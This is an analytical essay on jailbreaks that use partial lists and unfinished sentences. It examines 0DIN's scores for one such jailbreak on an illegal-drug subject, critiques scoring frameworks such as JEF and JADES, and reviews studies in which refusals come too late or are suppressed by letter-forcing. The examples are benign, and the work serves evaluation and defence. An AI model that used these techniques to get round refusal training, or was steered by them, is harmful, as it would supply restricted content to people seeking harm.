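The simplest mechanism for continuing a pattern is an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two properties: they find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and they raise the score of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head favours "sat", and the same rule applies to any pair of tokens. The paper argues that these heads, along with looser versions that match similar tokens, might account for most in-context learning. Its evidence is strong and causal for small models, but mostly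 correlational for large ones.

An induction head can copy the layout of a list, such as its commas or bullet points, but a word that isn't in the prompt, such as "yeast", has to come from the model's weights. The simplest possibility is association, in which "flour", "water" and "salt" each raise the score of "yeast" because they often appear near it in the training text.

Later work also gives induction heads a smaller role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples illustrates. Adding this output to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt disabled each type of head in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on prompts with ten worked examples. Disabling function vector heads greatly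 reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also strong function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement mainly to what each team measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a poor guide to how well it learns a task from examples. The two mechanisms are related, since many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

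### Does a model have to represent the category?

It seems obvious that anyone who can complete a list must know what it is a list of, but *Bayesian Sets* is a counterexample. For data made up of yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is unusually common in a particular encyclopedia article, Ghahramani and Heller show that the logarithm of the score is a weighted sum:

log score(x) = c + Σ_j q_j x_j

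Each x_j is 1 if the candidate has feature j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights q_j and the constant c depend only on the list and the background data. The program adds up the weights without naming a category or choosing between several. This is a kind of association, but it gives exactly the same answer as Bayesian averaging. So we can't tell from a correct completion whether a model identified a category or only combined many associations.

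Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, gives some reason to think that models often represent categories. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which a model has to pick out certain items from a list, such as all the fruit. They found a small number of attention heads that encode the test an item has to pass. When they transferred this representation to a prompt with a different list, even one in another format or language, the model filtered the new list by the same test. This is close to storing a category separately from its members.

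The same paper found that models sometimes use another method, checking each item as they read it and attaching the result to that item. The prompt for a filtering task also normally states what to look for, but with a partial list the model has to work that out.

Other studies suggest that models can work with patterns and meanings as well as exact words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "symbolic induction heads", which contribute to in-context learning on tasks about relations between items. The outputs of these heads resemble function vectors. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that some heads copy exact tokens, while others copy whole words and are also responsible for translating them. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they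 would otherwise have copied exactly.

None of these studies looked inside a model while it completed a restricted list. Most likely, a model doesn't need an explicit representation of the category to do this, but large models often have one, especially for familiar subjects.

A model can also give the right item while unsure of the category. Suppose pasta were twice as likely as bread before the model saw the list. Pasta would then be slightly more probable than bread given flour, water and salt, at 0.50 to 0.49. Yeast would still be the most likely missing item, at 0.49 compared with 0.25 for eggs, because pasta's probability is split between two missing ingredients. The model would still have narrowed the subject to two kinds of dough. If its developer had trained it to refuse all questions about dough, it would have enough information to recognise this as one. But it might still answer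 "yeast" if its training never linked that information to refusing.

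## What the published list-completion test found

0DIN tested Vasiliev's jailbreak on a restricted subject, the making of an illegal drug, and scored the answers of seven models from 0 to 100. 0DIN reports these results:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Meta | 82 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 82 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 73 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 73 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 64 |
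| Command R | Cohere | 55 |
| Mistral 8B | Mistral | 55 |

The mean score is about 69. Four of the seven models reach 70, the minimum score on this test for 0DIN to accept a jailbreak for a bounty. GPT-4 is on the list of affected models but has no score.

A score of 82 means that an answer contained much of what the test looks for, not that the jailbreak worked on 82% of attempts. If a model refuses half the time, scoring 0, and otherwise gives answers that score 80, its average score is 40 and its best is 80. Its attack success rate is 50% if scores of 70 or more count as successes. 0DIN doesn't say whether its figures are averages, best results or grades for single answers.

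All seven models ran at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature, T, controls how random a model's choice of words is. The software divides every token's score by T before applying the softmax, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. If "toast" is 1.83 times as probable as "bread" at a temperature of 1, it is about 2.4 times as probable at 0.7. Answers still vary a lot at 0.7, so a score from a single try could easily be unrepresentative.

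The only scores are 55, 64, 73 and 82, which are 6/11, 7/11, 8/11 and 9/11 as rounded percentages. The simplest explanation is that 0DIN graded one answer per model on a checklist worth eleven equal points, because an average over several answers would usually fall between these values. This is only an inference. Eleven pass-or-fail tries per model would give the same pattern, though that would conflict with 0DIN's description of its scores as grades of content. If the checklist explanation is right, GPT-4o, which passes the bounty threshold, scored one checklist point more than o3-mini, which doesn't.

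### The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework

The drug test belongs to a scoring system that 0DIN built to rank jailbreaks, much as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System ranks software flaws. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* describes three things that make a jailbreak serious: how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on, and its output fidelity, meaning how detailed, correct and plausible the resulting answers are. A formula combines them into a score from 0 to 10:

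JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors affected, BM the share of models affected, RT the share of subjects the jailbreak works on, and FD the average fidelity score divided by 100. 0DIN's example is a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

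The seven scores for Vasiliev's jailbreak are fidelity scores. Thal (2026) writes in *JEF Framework Expansion*, an announcement on 0DIN's blog, that every vulnerability 0DIN discloses also has a combined score, but the report on this jailbreak doesn't include one.

The missing score can be estimated, but the result depends on how 0DIN counts models and subjects. The eight affected models come from five vendors, the most that 0DIN counts, so BV is 1. 0DIN also caps the number of models, at 10 in its software package's documentation and at 31 on its website, so BM is either 0.8 or about 0.26. 0DIN gives results for only one subject, and RT is 0 for a jailbreak that can't be redirected to others. With RT at 0 and an average fidelity of 0.69, the combined score is about 5.8 under the lower cap and 5.0 under the higher one. If RT were 1/3, for one subject out of three, either score would rise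 by a full point.

Fidelity depends on both what a model knows and whether it refuses. Command R and Mistral 8B have the lowest scores in the table, although 0DIN considers both too permissive. Mistral 8B is small, with about 8 billion parameters, and may have answered readily without knowing much. A larger model could get the same score of 55 by knowing the whole list and withholding part of it. A developer would want to distinguish these cases because refusal training had an effect only in the second.

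The package documentation excludes Mistral's models and Command R from scoring on this subject. Without them, the mean rises to 73, and three of the remaining four models pass.

### Did the test change?

0DIN has changed its description of the drug test, but it isn't clear whether the test itself changed after the July 2025 disclosure. In its undated package documentation, 0DIN says it grades responses on "detail and procedural correctness" and calls the method "non-perfect". By May 27, 2026, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* described at least one of the framework's other tests as weighted detection of particular content. By September 5, 0DIN also described the drug test as detecting expected content, and said that items mentioned as warnings in a hedged refusal earn no credit.

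That last rule could make a real difference to the scores. Suppose a test about bread looks for the words flour, water, salt and yeast. If a model refused to discuss baking but mentioned flour and yeast in a safety warning, a simple word search would give the refusal half marks. If the 2025 version of the drug test had no such rule, some of the seven scores may include undeserved points.

Thal reports that the framework grew from four tests to seven by March 2026, but doesn't mention any change to the drug test. He says its graded scoring distinguishes a model that mentions an item in passing from one that explains a whole process. 0DIN hasn't said which version of the test produced the published scores, so comparing them with scores from the current version would be risky.

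### Credit for repeating the user's items

This kind of score has a bigger problem with partial lists. In the examples in 0DIN's package documentation, the scoring program receives only the model's response, so it can't identify which items the user typed in. This usually matters little, because in most jailbreaks the user supplies none of the restricted content. But a user with a partial list supplies some of it, and a model that fills in a table may well print the whole table again.

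Suppose the bread test gives 25 points for each of the four ingredients. A user types in flour, water and salt and asks what is missing:

| Model's answer | Content score | Net disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| "Flour, water and salt. Nothing is missing." | 75 | None |
| "Yeast." | 25 | Yeast |
| "Flour, water, salt and yeast." | 100 | Yeast |
| "Flour, water, salt and chalk." | 75 | None |

With a threshold of 70, the first answer, which is wrong and gives the user no new ingredient, would pass, while the second, which contains everything the user wanted, would fail.

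Net disclosure fixes this by leaving out the user's own items. To compare lists of different lengths, a tester can divide it by the number of items that were missing to begin with:

Share of missing items disclosed = |(A ∩ S) \ K| / |S \ K|

S is the full set, K is what the user supplied and A is what the answer contains. Vertical bars mean "the number of items in". The share is 0% for the first and fourth answers and 100% for the second and third.

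Some of the items counted in 0DIN's scores could be repeated from the user's list. If the test does look for eleven items and the user's list contained k of them, an answer with c of the eleven must include at least c − k new items and at most the smaller of c and 11 − k. If k were five, Mistral Large's nine items would include between four and six new ones, and Command R's six would include between one and six. Command R could therefore have disclosed more new items than Mistral Large despite scoring 27 points lower. 0DIN's report includes neither k nor the answers, so the scores alone don't show how the models rank by new items disclosed.

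The models probably didn't just repeat their prompts. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* states that 0DIN researchers review every validated submission, and a reviewer would presumably notice an answer that added nothing to the prompt. The scores are decent evidence that these models supplied some restricted content, but a poor measure of how much.

Net disclosure has weaknesses of its own. It gives every item equal value, although bread without salt is only bland and bread without yeast is flat. It also ignores wrong items, as does any score that only detects expected content. An answer that named forty common groceries would include all four bread ingredients and score 100. The user would still have to work out which four of the forty belonged. Testers can catch this by also reporting precision:

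Precision = |A ∩ S| / |A|

The list of groceries has a precision of 4/40, or 10%. 0DIN's current description of the drug test mentions no deduction for wrong items, and its report on the jailbreak mentions no separate check that the answers were correct.

### Missing comparisons

0DIN's report also doesn't give the number of tries. In its package documentation, 0DIN asks for "consistent reproducibility across evaluations", which suggests that someone ran the jailbreak more than once. But a researcher willing to keep trying could consider a jailbreak reproducible whether it worked nine times in ten or only three.

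The report also omits the number of models that resisted. It lists the affected models, but the framework's formula divides their number by the number evaluated. No model from Anthropic or Google is on the list. Their models may have refused, or nobody may have tried the jailbreak on them, and these possibilities would lead to very different conclusions about how common the weakness is. Bounty programmes tend to produce this gap because researchers submit what worked.

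The scores also cover only one subject. The framework has tests for several others, and results from two or three would have shown whether the models were generally vulnerable to partial lists or had poor refusal training on one topic.

The most important omission is a comparison with direct requests. If GPT-4o would have scored 73 when asked outright, the partial list added nothing.

MLCommons, the consortium whose benchmark compared plain and rewritten requests, has a name for what an attack adds. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines the Resilience Gap as the difference between a model's safety score under normal conditions and its score under attack:

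Resilience Gap = safety score on ordinary prompts − safety score on jailbreak prompts

The same evaluator judges both sets of responses, so any strictness or leniency affects both. In the first version of the benchmark, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade. The attacks included role-play, misdirection and encoding. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the models, so readers cannot look up a baseline for the seven models that 0DIN tested.

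A Resilience Gap for partial lists should count the same missing names in both conditions. A direct request for the seven dwarfs leaves seven names to disclose, while a request that already contains four leaves only three, so counting every new name would make the direct request look more revealing than it is. Suppose the pub quiz model gives an average of 0.2 of the three missing names per answer over a hundred direct requests and 2.1 over a hundred partial lists. The partial list then adds 1.9 names per answer. If the model gave 2.0 of them when asked directly, the partial list would add only 0.1, because the model would already disclose most of the missing names without it.

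### Grading an answer in parts

Other researchers have tried to make the judge better at recognising partial answers. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, describe a system that grades a response roughly as a teacher marks an exam answer. One language model breaks the original question into at most five sub-questions and gives each a weight. Another removes irrelevant sentences from the response. The system then matches the remaining sentences to the sub-questions and scores each sub-answer on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. The final score is a weighted sum:

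Score = Σ_i w_i s_i

The weights w_i add up to one, and s_i is the score for sub-question i. A total of 0.25 or less is a failure, 0.75 or more is a success, and anything between is a partial success.

Chu and colleagues compared JADES with their own human labels on 400 pairs of questions and responses. It matched 98.5% of the labels when partial successes counted as successes, and 86.3% when they were a separate category. Partial answers are evidently harder to grade, even with a system designed for them.

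They then used it to regrade five well-known jailbreak methods on four models. One method's success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from a previously reported 93% to 69%. For every method, complete answers made up at most a quarter of the successes, and the share tended to be lower for methods that altered the original question a lot. The models are old, but the finding is a good reason to be suspicious of any test that reports only whether a jailbreak worked. Jiang, Li and colleagues similarly complain that the usual yes-or-no labels don't measure how severe the harm is.

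Some items matter more than others, so each gets a weight. A question about bread might split into what forms the dough (flour and water, weight 0.4), what seasons it (salt, 0.1) and what makes it rise (yeast, 0.5). These weights are invented, but yeast gets more than salt because it matters more.

JADES would still give credit for repeating items from the prompt, because it receives the original question and the response but not the prompt the user sent. An answer that repeats flour, water and salt scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The answer "Yeast" also scores 0.5, so both count as partial successes. The two methods work better together, because leaving out the sub-questions the user had already answered reduces the first score to zero and keeps the second at 0.5.

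Chu and colleagues also added a fact-checking component to JADES that splits a response into separate claims and verifies each one, the kind of check that would have caught "chalk". On 200 responses to 50 questions with reference answers from Wikipedia, JADES reached 97% accuracy with this component, over 10% better than without it.

Scale AI's *Fortress* takes a similar approach, with a separate rubric for each prompt and a panel of language models as judges, and it criticises "brittle keyword-based checks". But keyword checks have advantages for lists, because the right answers are known in advance and a program can look for them consistently and with little compute. A language-model judge might accept a plausible but invented item, or refuse to grade the answer.

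Any judge's average accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it grades answers to partial-list prompts. MLCommons (2026) recommends measuring a judge's performance separately for each family of attacks, because an overall figure can hide systematic blind spots. A judge could be right on 98% of its validation data and still be wrong about nearly every answer that repeats the user's items, if such answers were rare in that data.

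### Severity scales

Even a good measure of disclosure wouldn't show how serious the disclosure is. The 2026 draft scales from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum are intended to rate severity, at least for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's scale has four parts. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon someone could use it. The total determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0.

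The Frontier Model Forum's system has four similar parts, each scored from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware, the capability gain score sets both the minimum and maximum for the other scores, and the Forum advises against relying on the system while it collects comments.

0DIN's formula has no equivalent of capability gain. One of its standard tests measures how much of the first chapter of a Harry Potter book a model reproduces. A perfect copy would get a fidelity score of 100, even though the book is easy to get elsewhere. That makes sense for a copyright test, where the copying itself is the harm. With a list on a dangerous subject, most of the harm comes from what the list enables the user to do, and a high fidelity score doesn't show that the user can do anything new.

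Net disclosure is closer to capability gain but not the same, because it counts yeast as disclosed even if the recipe is printed on every flour packet.

The two cyber scales do not cover drugs, and even if they did, they would be awkward to apply to Vasiliev's jailbreak. The jailbreak is simple and public, so it would probably rate high for ease of use and discoverability. But its breadth is unknown because 0DIN reports only one subject, and its capability gain is unknown because nobody has published the net disclosure.

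Ratings are also open to dispute because the people who assign them have a stake in the result. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave says AI companies have an incentive to downplay the severity of outside researchers' findings. 0DIN may have the opposite incentive, since it sells a scanner based on the jailbreaks it collects. These incentives don't prove that a particular rating is wrong, but they are reasons to publish the answers' net disclosure alongside it.

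### Low severity and significant risk

0DIN's two ratings of Vasiliev's jailbreak are compatible because severity describes the type of security failure and social impact describes the possible harm to society.

0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* offers $500 for low-severity failures, which cover unsafe output in a single turn and refusals that a user gets around without extracting private data. The higher tiers are for failures such as leaking confidential documents or letting an attacker run code on someone else's computer. By this standard, a chat model completing a list is a fairly minor failure, because nobody has gained unauthorized access to anything.

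0DIN's *Social Impact Score (SIS)* has five levels, from minimal to critical, and its example for level 3 is getting around safeguards to obtain instructions for making illicit substances. The test's subject is enough to explain its "Significant Risk" rating, so the rating is not evidence that the seven models disclosed a lot. An answer that repeated the user's items and added one more would presumably have received the same rating.

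The low rating doesn't fit 0DIN's tiers perfectly, though. The medium tier, worth $2,500, includes jailbreaks that are "reproducible across models from different providers", and this one affected models from five providers. 0DIN may have written that definition after it rated the jailbreak. Its pages also give different ranges for jailbreaks of this type. The bounty terms updated on October 2, 2026, allow starting severities from low to high, while *Program Scope* lists payments between $500 and $1,000, near the bottom of the scale.

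### Newer models

The seven scored models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have replaced most of them several times. Neither 0DIN's report nor Thal's announcement includes a score for any model released in 2026. AVID lists its entry as a "measurement", but its figures are the same seven scores.

Broader tests of newer models don't fill the gap. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, launched a public tracker on December 1 with 17 benchmarks and results for models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its announcement doesn't mention a test of list completion. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models it tested. However, a model that resists every universal jailbreak can still complete a particular list.

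Some indirect evidence suggests that the jailbreak has become less effective. Under its current terms, 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model once it decides that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models". If the same rule applied in February 2026, 0DIN must have believed that developers had largely dealt with this one. It hasn't published the results behind any such judgement, which it can make at its "sole discretion" under the terms. Thal recommends the automated version for regression testing, which checks that an old flaw hasn't come back. Anyone who runs it on a current model will also need to ask for the same information directly, or a high score will be as hard to interpret as the first seven.

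## What controlled tests with unfinished sentences show

0DIN's report doesn't compare partial lists with direct requests. The closest comparison is a study of unfinished sentences, *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. Kim, Park and Choi (2026) gave models the same harmful questions in two forms, as a finished question and as text that breaks off partway through an answer. In the pub quiz, the two forms might be "Which dwarf has an allergy?" and "The dwarf with an allergy is called".

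### The same question in two forms

The questions cover subjects that OpenAI's usage rules prohibited in 2023. Kim and colleagues describe six categories of 30 questions each but give a total of 210. Their appendix lists seven categories, including fraud, malware and hate speech, which matches the total, so "six" is almost certainly a mistake.

The unfinished version replaces the question mark with a comma and adds one of nine kinds of opening, each a few words that begin an answer. Five introduce a method, a numbered step, the first item in a sequence, an example or a tool. The other four cite a source, signal agreement, propose a hypothetical case or correct what came before.

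The models were Gemma 3 from Google (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 from Alibaba (4 and 32 billion) and Llama 3.1 from Meta (8 billion). All are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kim and colleagues also included the base version of Llama for comparison.

Another model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the answers and gave each a harmfulness score H between 0 and 1. An attempt counted as a success if

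H > τ, with τ = 0

so any score above zero was enough.

### More harmful answers, with a caveat

Every model had a higher success rate on the unfinished prompts. The safety-trained Llama rose from 32.9% on finished questions to 57.9% on unfinished ones, and Qwen3-4B from 24.3% to 32.6%. On XSTest, a separate set with 200 unsafe prompts, the safety-trained Llama rose from 59.0% to 75.1%. The increase means little for the base version of Llama, because it usually stopped without writing anything after a finished question and scored 0%.

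These figures for Llama and Qwen3-4B come from raw text, without the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. The markers matter a lot because they end the user's turn. The model then starts its own turn, where it can more easily refuse, instead of treating the unfinished sentence as text to continue.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with the markers in place:

| Model | Markers | Finished question | Unfinished sentence |
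|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 42.4% | 65.5% |

They conclude that the effect persists with the markers, but for Llama the gap shrinks to 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 210 finished questions. For Qwen3-4B the gap grows to 23 points and both rates rise, which they don't explain. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the markers out, so the raw-text results describe a real weakness, but they are a poor guide to chat websites, which use the markers.

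### Does the threshold create the effect?

A threshold of zero is very lenient. The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.0 to 0.2 as "no harmful content" and give 0.2 as the right score for explaining general cybersecurity concepts, so such an explanation would count as a successful jailbreak.

Kim and colleagues checked whether stricter thresholds changed the result. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their figures:

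| Score needed for success | Finished question | Unfinished sentence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% | 1.5 |
| Above 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% | 1.6 |
| Above 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% | 1.8 |
| Above 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% | 1.9 |

The lenient threshold inflates both rates, but it doesn't create the difference between them. It even makes the relative difference look smaller, because harmless answers make up a larger share of the "successes" on finished questions. Hardly any answer of either kind scored above 0.9.

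The measured success rate also depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests succeeded 100% of the time when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded them. Kim and colleagues argue that a biased judge wouldn't affect their comparison, since the bias would apply equally to both kinds of prompt. They had people and two other automated judges grade the safety-trained Llama's answers for one kind of opening. The human judges counted 24.8% of answers to finished questions and 47.1% of answers to unfinished ones as successes. With the Gemma judge, the rates were 32.9% and 63.3%.

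The judge's bias added about 16 percentage points to the unfinished form's success rate and about 8 to the other, which inflated the gap from 22 points to 30. But the unfinished form nearly doubled the success rate according to both judges. The human figures are good evidence that the effect is real, at least for this model and the opening without the markers.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found that how much commonly used judges disagreed depended on which model they were grading, even though all four graded models were derived from the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed which of two Claude models looked more vulnerable. Since a Gemma model graded everything in Kim and colleagues' main test, their results don't reliably show whether Gemma, Qwen or Llama is the safest.

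### Why some openings are safer

Success rates varied widely across the nine kinds of opening. Openings that commit the sentence to a procedure had some of the highest rates. Hypothetical and corrective openings succeeded less often than the finished question, even though they also left a sentence unfinished.

Kim and colleagues propose that an opening is more dangerous when a refusal would fit badly after it. For example, "The dwarf with an allergy is called I can't reveal that" is ungrammatical. A refusal reads naturally after words that correct or take back what came before, so the proposal explains the corrective openings well. For the hypothetical openings, they suggest that the wording creates psychological distance by making the request sound like a scenario. This explanation is harder to test, and such distance could just as plausibly make a model more willing to answer.

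The tests didn't measure how well a refusal fits after each opening, though it would be fairly easy to use a base model to estimate the probability of a standard refusal after each one. If the explanation is right, the jailbreak's success rate should fall as that probability rises. Without this measurement, the explanation rests mostly on a pattern found by looking at the results.

### Refusals that come too late

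If a refusal doesn't fit in the middle of a sentence, it should appear once the sentence is over. Kim and colleagues define refusal distance as the number of tokens a model writes before it begins to refuse. They found that models usually wrote harmful content before the end of the sentence and refused after it. Instructions that discouraged the model from ending its sentence also increased the refusal distance, as their account predicts.

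An earlier workshop paper by the same team, Kim, Park and Choi (2025), *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, separates answers that were harmful throughout from those in which the model gave harmful content and then refused. For one of the two openings it tested, the results were:

| Safety-trained model | Harmful, no refusal | Harmful, then refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4% | 26% |
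| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 26% |

Gemma refused after most of its harmful answers, so its training clearly covered the subject, but the refusal came one sentence too late.

This matters for measuring list completions. Suppose the quiz model writes "Bashful, Dopey and Sneezy. Sorry, I can't give out quiz answers." A judge that searches for refusal phrases would record a refusal, even though the model disclosed three names.

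### Training a model to refuse mid-sentence

The obvious fix is to train the model to refuse immediately, even if the result is ungrammatical. Kim and colleagues call this abrupt refusal.

The researchers made 1,000 unfinished prompts from harmful requests in another research group's dataset, so that the training questions would differ from the test questions. The prompts had only three kinds of ending: a bare comma, an opening that introduces an example, and an opening that introduces a method. They paired each prompt with an immediate refusal and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Then they tested the model on their own questions with all nine openings.

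The training worked well for the opening that introduces a method: attacks succeeded less often and refusals came sooner. Results for the other endings used in training hardly changed. Among the openings the model hadn't seen in training, the one that introduces a numbered step improved, but most of the others barely changed and several got worse. The model improved more on finished questions than on unfinished ones, although it had trained only on unfinished ones.

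Kim and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut, which is to refuse when it sees the distinctive words that introduce a method. In their view, words that introduce an example are a weak signal because they appear in so much harmless text. This is plausible, but the test changed both the questions and, for most prompts, the opening. Where the training failed on a familiar opening, the unfamiliar question could be the cause.

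The 2025 workshop paper reports a much better result for a similar repair. After training on unfinished prompts, Llama's rate of harmful answers, including those that ended in a refusal, fell from 44% and 67% on the two openings tested to about 1% on each. One of these openings introduces an example, and openings of that kind barely improved in the later study. Neither paper explains the difference. The later study tested more openings, so its warning about generalisation is more informative, but the earlier result is a reason not to rule out this kind of training.

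The workshop paper also reports on a version trained only on finished requests, which almost never gave a harmful answer without refusing. On unfinished prompts, however, it gave harmful content before refusing in 15% of cases with one opening and 42% with the other. The training had made it more likely to refuse, but not early enough. A third model, which other researchers had hardened with latent adversarial training, gave harmful content on at most about 3% of prompts.

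Abrupt refusal training made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner, but its text got worse and harmful prompts succeeded more often. According to Kim and colleagues, Qwen normally handles a dangerous request by reinterpreting it as a safe one. Training it to use stock refusals may have disrupted this existing safeguard. Developers would therefore need to test this training on each model, and measure how often the model gives harmful answers as well as how soon it refuses.

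### Neurons linked to the end of a sentence

Kim and colleagues also tried to change when models end a sentence without retraining them. A neuron in a language model is a unit that computes a number, its activation, for each token. They looked for neurons whose activation x rises at the end of a sentence, using the standard correlation formula:

r = Cov(x, y) / (σ_x σ_y)

Here y is 1 where a sentence ends and 0 elsewhere, and the σ's are standard deviations. They selected neurons with r of at least 0.25 and multiplied their activations by a factor α while the model wrote its answer:

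new activation = α × old activation

In tests on Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, raising α from 0.25 to 2 produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers. At 4, the models refused less often and wrote unrelated text instead.

This is better evidence for the sentence-ending account than the timing of refusals alone, because the researchers intervened on the neurons and the refusals changed. But a correlation of 0.25 is low. Sentence endings account for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and such neurons may well do other things. The comparison also starts from neurons weakened to a quarter of their normal strength, so some of the improvement at α = 2 may come from undoing that weakening. It therefore doesn't show how much safer an unmodified model would become if these neurons were strengthened.

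A second set of neurons seemed to keep sentences going. Reducing these to a quarter of their normal strength made a model refuse more of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it still answered nearly as many of the harmless ones. Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 42.8% to 42.0%. Kim and colleagues say in their workshop paper that these steering experiments are not yet a practical defence.

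### From sentences to lists

A request to complete a list can be a full sentence, such as "Who else belongs with Doc, Grumpy, Happy and Sleepy?", and "I can't reveal that" is a natural reply. If only the tendency to finish incomplete sentences delayed refusals, a model should refuse this question about as often as a request for all seven names.

Two features of a request need separating, whether the user supplies some of the items and whether the text breaks off:

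| | Finished question | Unfinished text |
|---|---|---|
| No names supplied | "Who are the seven dwarfs?" | "The seven dwarfs are" |
| Four names supplied | "Who else belongs with Doc, Grumpy, Happy and Sleepy?" | "Doc, Grumpy, Happy, Sleepy," |

Kim and colleagues' experiment is in the top row, and pattern-completion jailbreaks are in the bottom row. Testing all four versions would show how much the supplied names and the unfinished text each add, and whether they reinforce each other.

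Finished questions can also suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and removed the answer options to make open questions. They tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with the usual chat markers in place. Llama refused some of the open questions in most of ten tries, but it almost never refused the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, and it answered those correctly about as often as questions it had never refused.

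The options were not the main cause. On questions Llama tended to refuse, the word that usually begins its refusals had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and options. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced this to about 0.05. Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled ten attention heads that help select the letter. The probability rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05 in Llama but did not recover in Qwen. The heads therefore explain part of the effect in Llama, but much of the effect remains unexplained.

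A blank in a list might work like a multiple-choice question, since both call for a short, specific answer. But a multiple-choice user has already supplied every option, so a correct letter only confirms one of them. To complete a list, the model has to recall something the user didn't write, which might make it more likely to refuse.

In *HarDBench*, Kim, Han and Chang (2026) tested eight models and found that an unfinished harmful draft alone had no consistent effect. When the draft came with a complete request to improve it, success rates rose sharply in all eight. This, too, suggests that the task a user sets can matter more than a gap in the text.

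The tendency to finish a sentence could still matter once the model has begun its answer. If the model starts by copying the user's table, it soon reaches the blank cell, where a missing item fits better than an apology. A refusal would then probably come after the table, as it came after the sentence in Kim and colleagues' tests. Comparing models' answers could test this hypothesis. If it is correct, models that reprint the table should disclose more of the missing items before refusing than models that begin with a new sentence.

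### Larger and newer models

The main models in the unfinished-sentence study have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the experiments with training and neurons used only the smaller ones. Kim and colleagues report that the more recent models in their set resisted better. They also tested two closed models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, where the average harmfulness score was below 0.1 for every opening, within the range defined as harmless in the judge's instructions. They give no scores for finished questions, so these results can't show whether breaking off the sentence made any difference. The numbered-step opening, among the most effective in the open models, had the lowest score in GPT-4o.

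The effect of a question's format can vary greatly between models. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report peak success rates for human-written multiple-choice questions of at least 70% on Llama-3.1-8B and over 90% on Qwen3-4B, compared with under 6% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The gap narrowed considerably on questions written by other models. The percentages from the unfinished-sentence study are therefore not a reliable guide to the leading models of late 2026.

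Models that reason before answering may also behave differently. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a model's reasoning influences whether it refuses, and that for some prompts, different reasoning led to different outcomes. Such a model can work out what a partial list is about and decide to refuse before its answer contains an unfinished sentence or table.

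## Why refusal training can miss a completion request

A request to complete a list can be a finished, grammatical question, so the awkwardness of refusing in mid-sentence can't fully explain why models answer one. A broader explanation concerns what refusal training covers. It has four premises:

1. Models continue text by default, and training adds refusal on top.
2. Whether a model refuses depends on features it learned from training examples.
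3. Few of those examples ask the model to complete something.
4. A model can complete lists in more situations than it has learned to refuse in.

If all four hold, some partial lists will get answers that direct questions don't. The argument doesn't predict how many.

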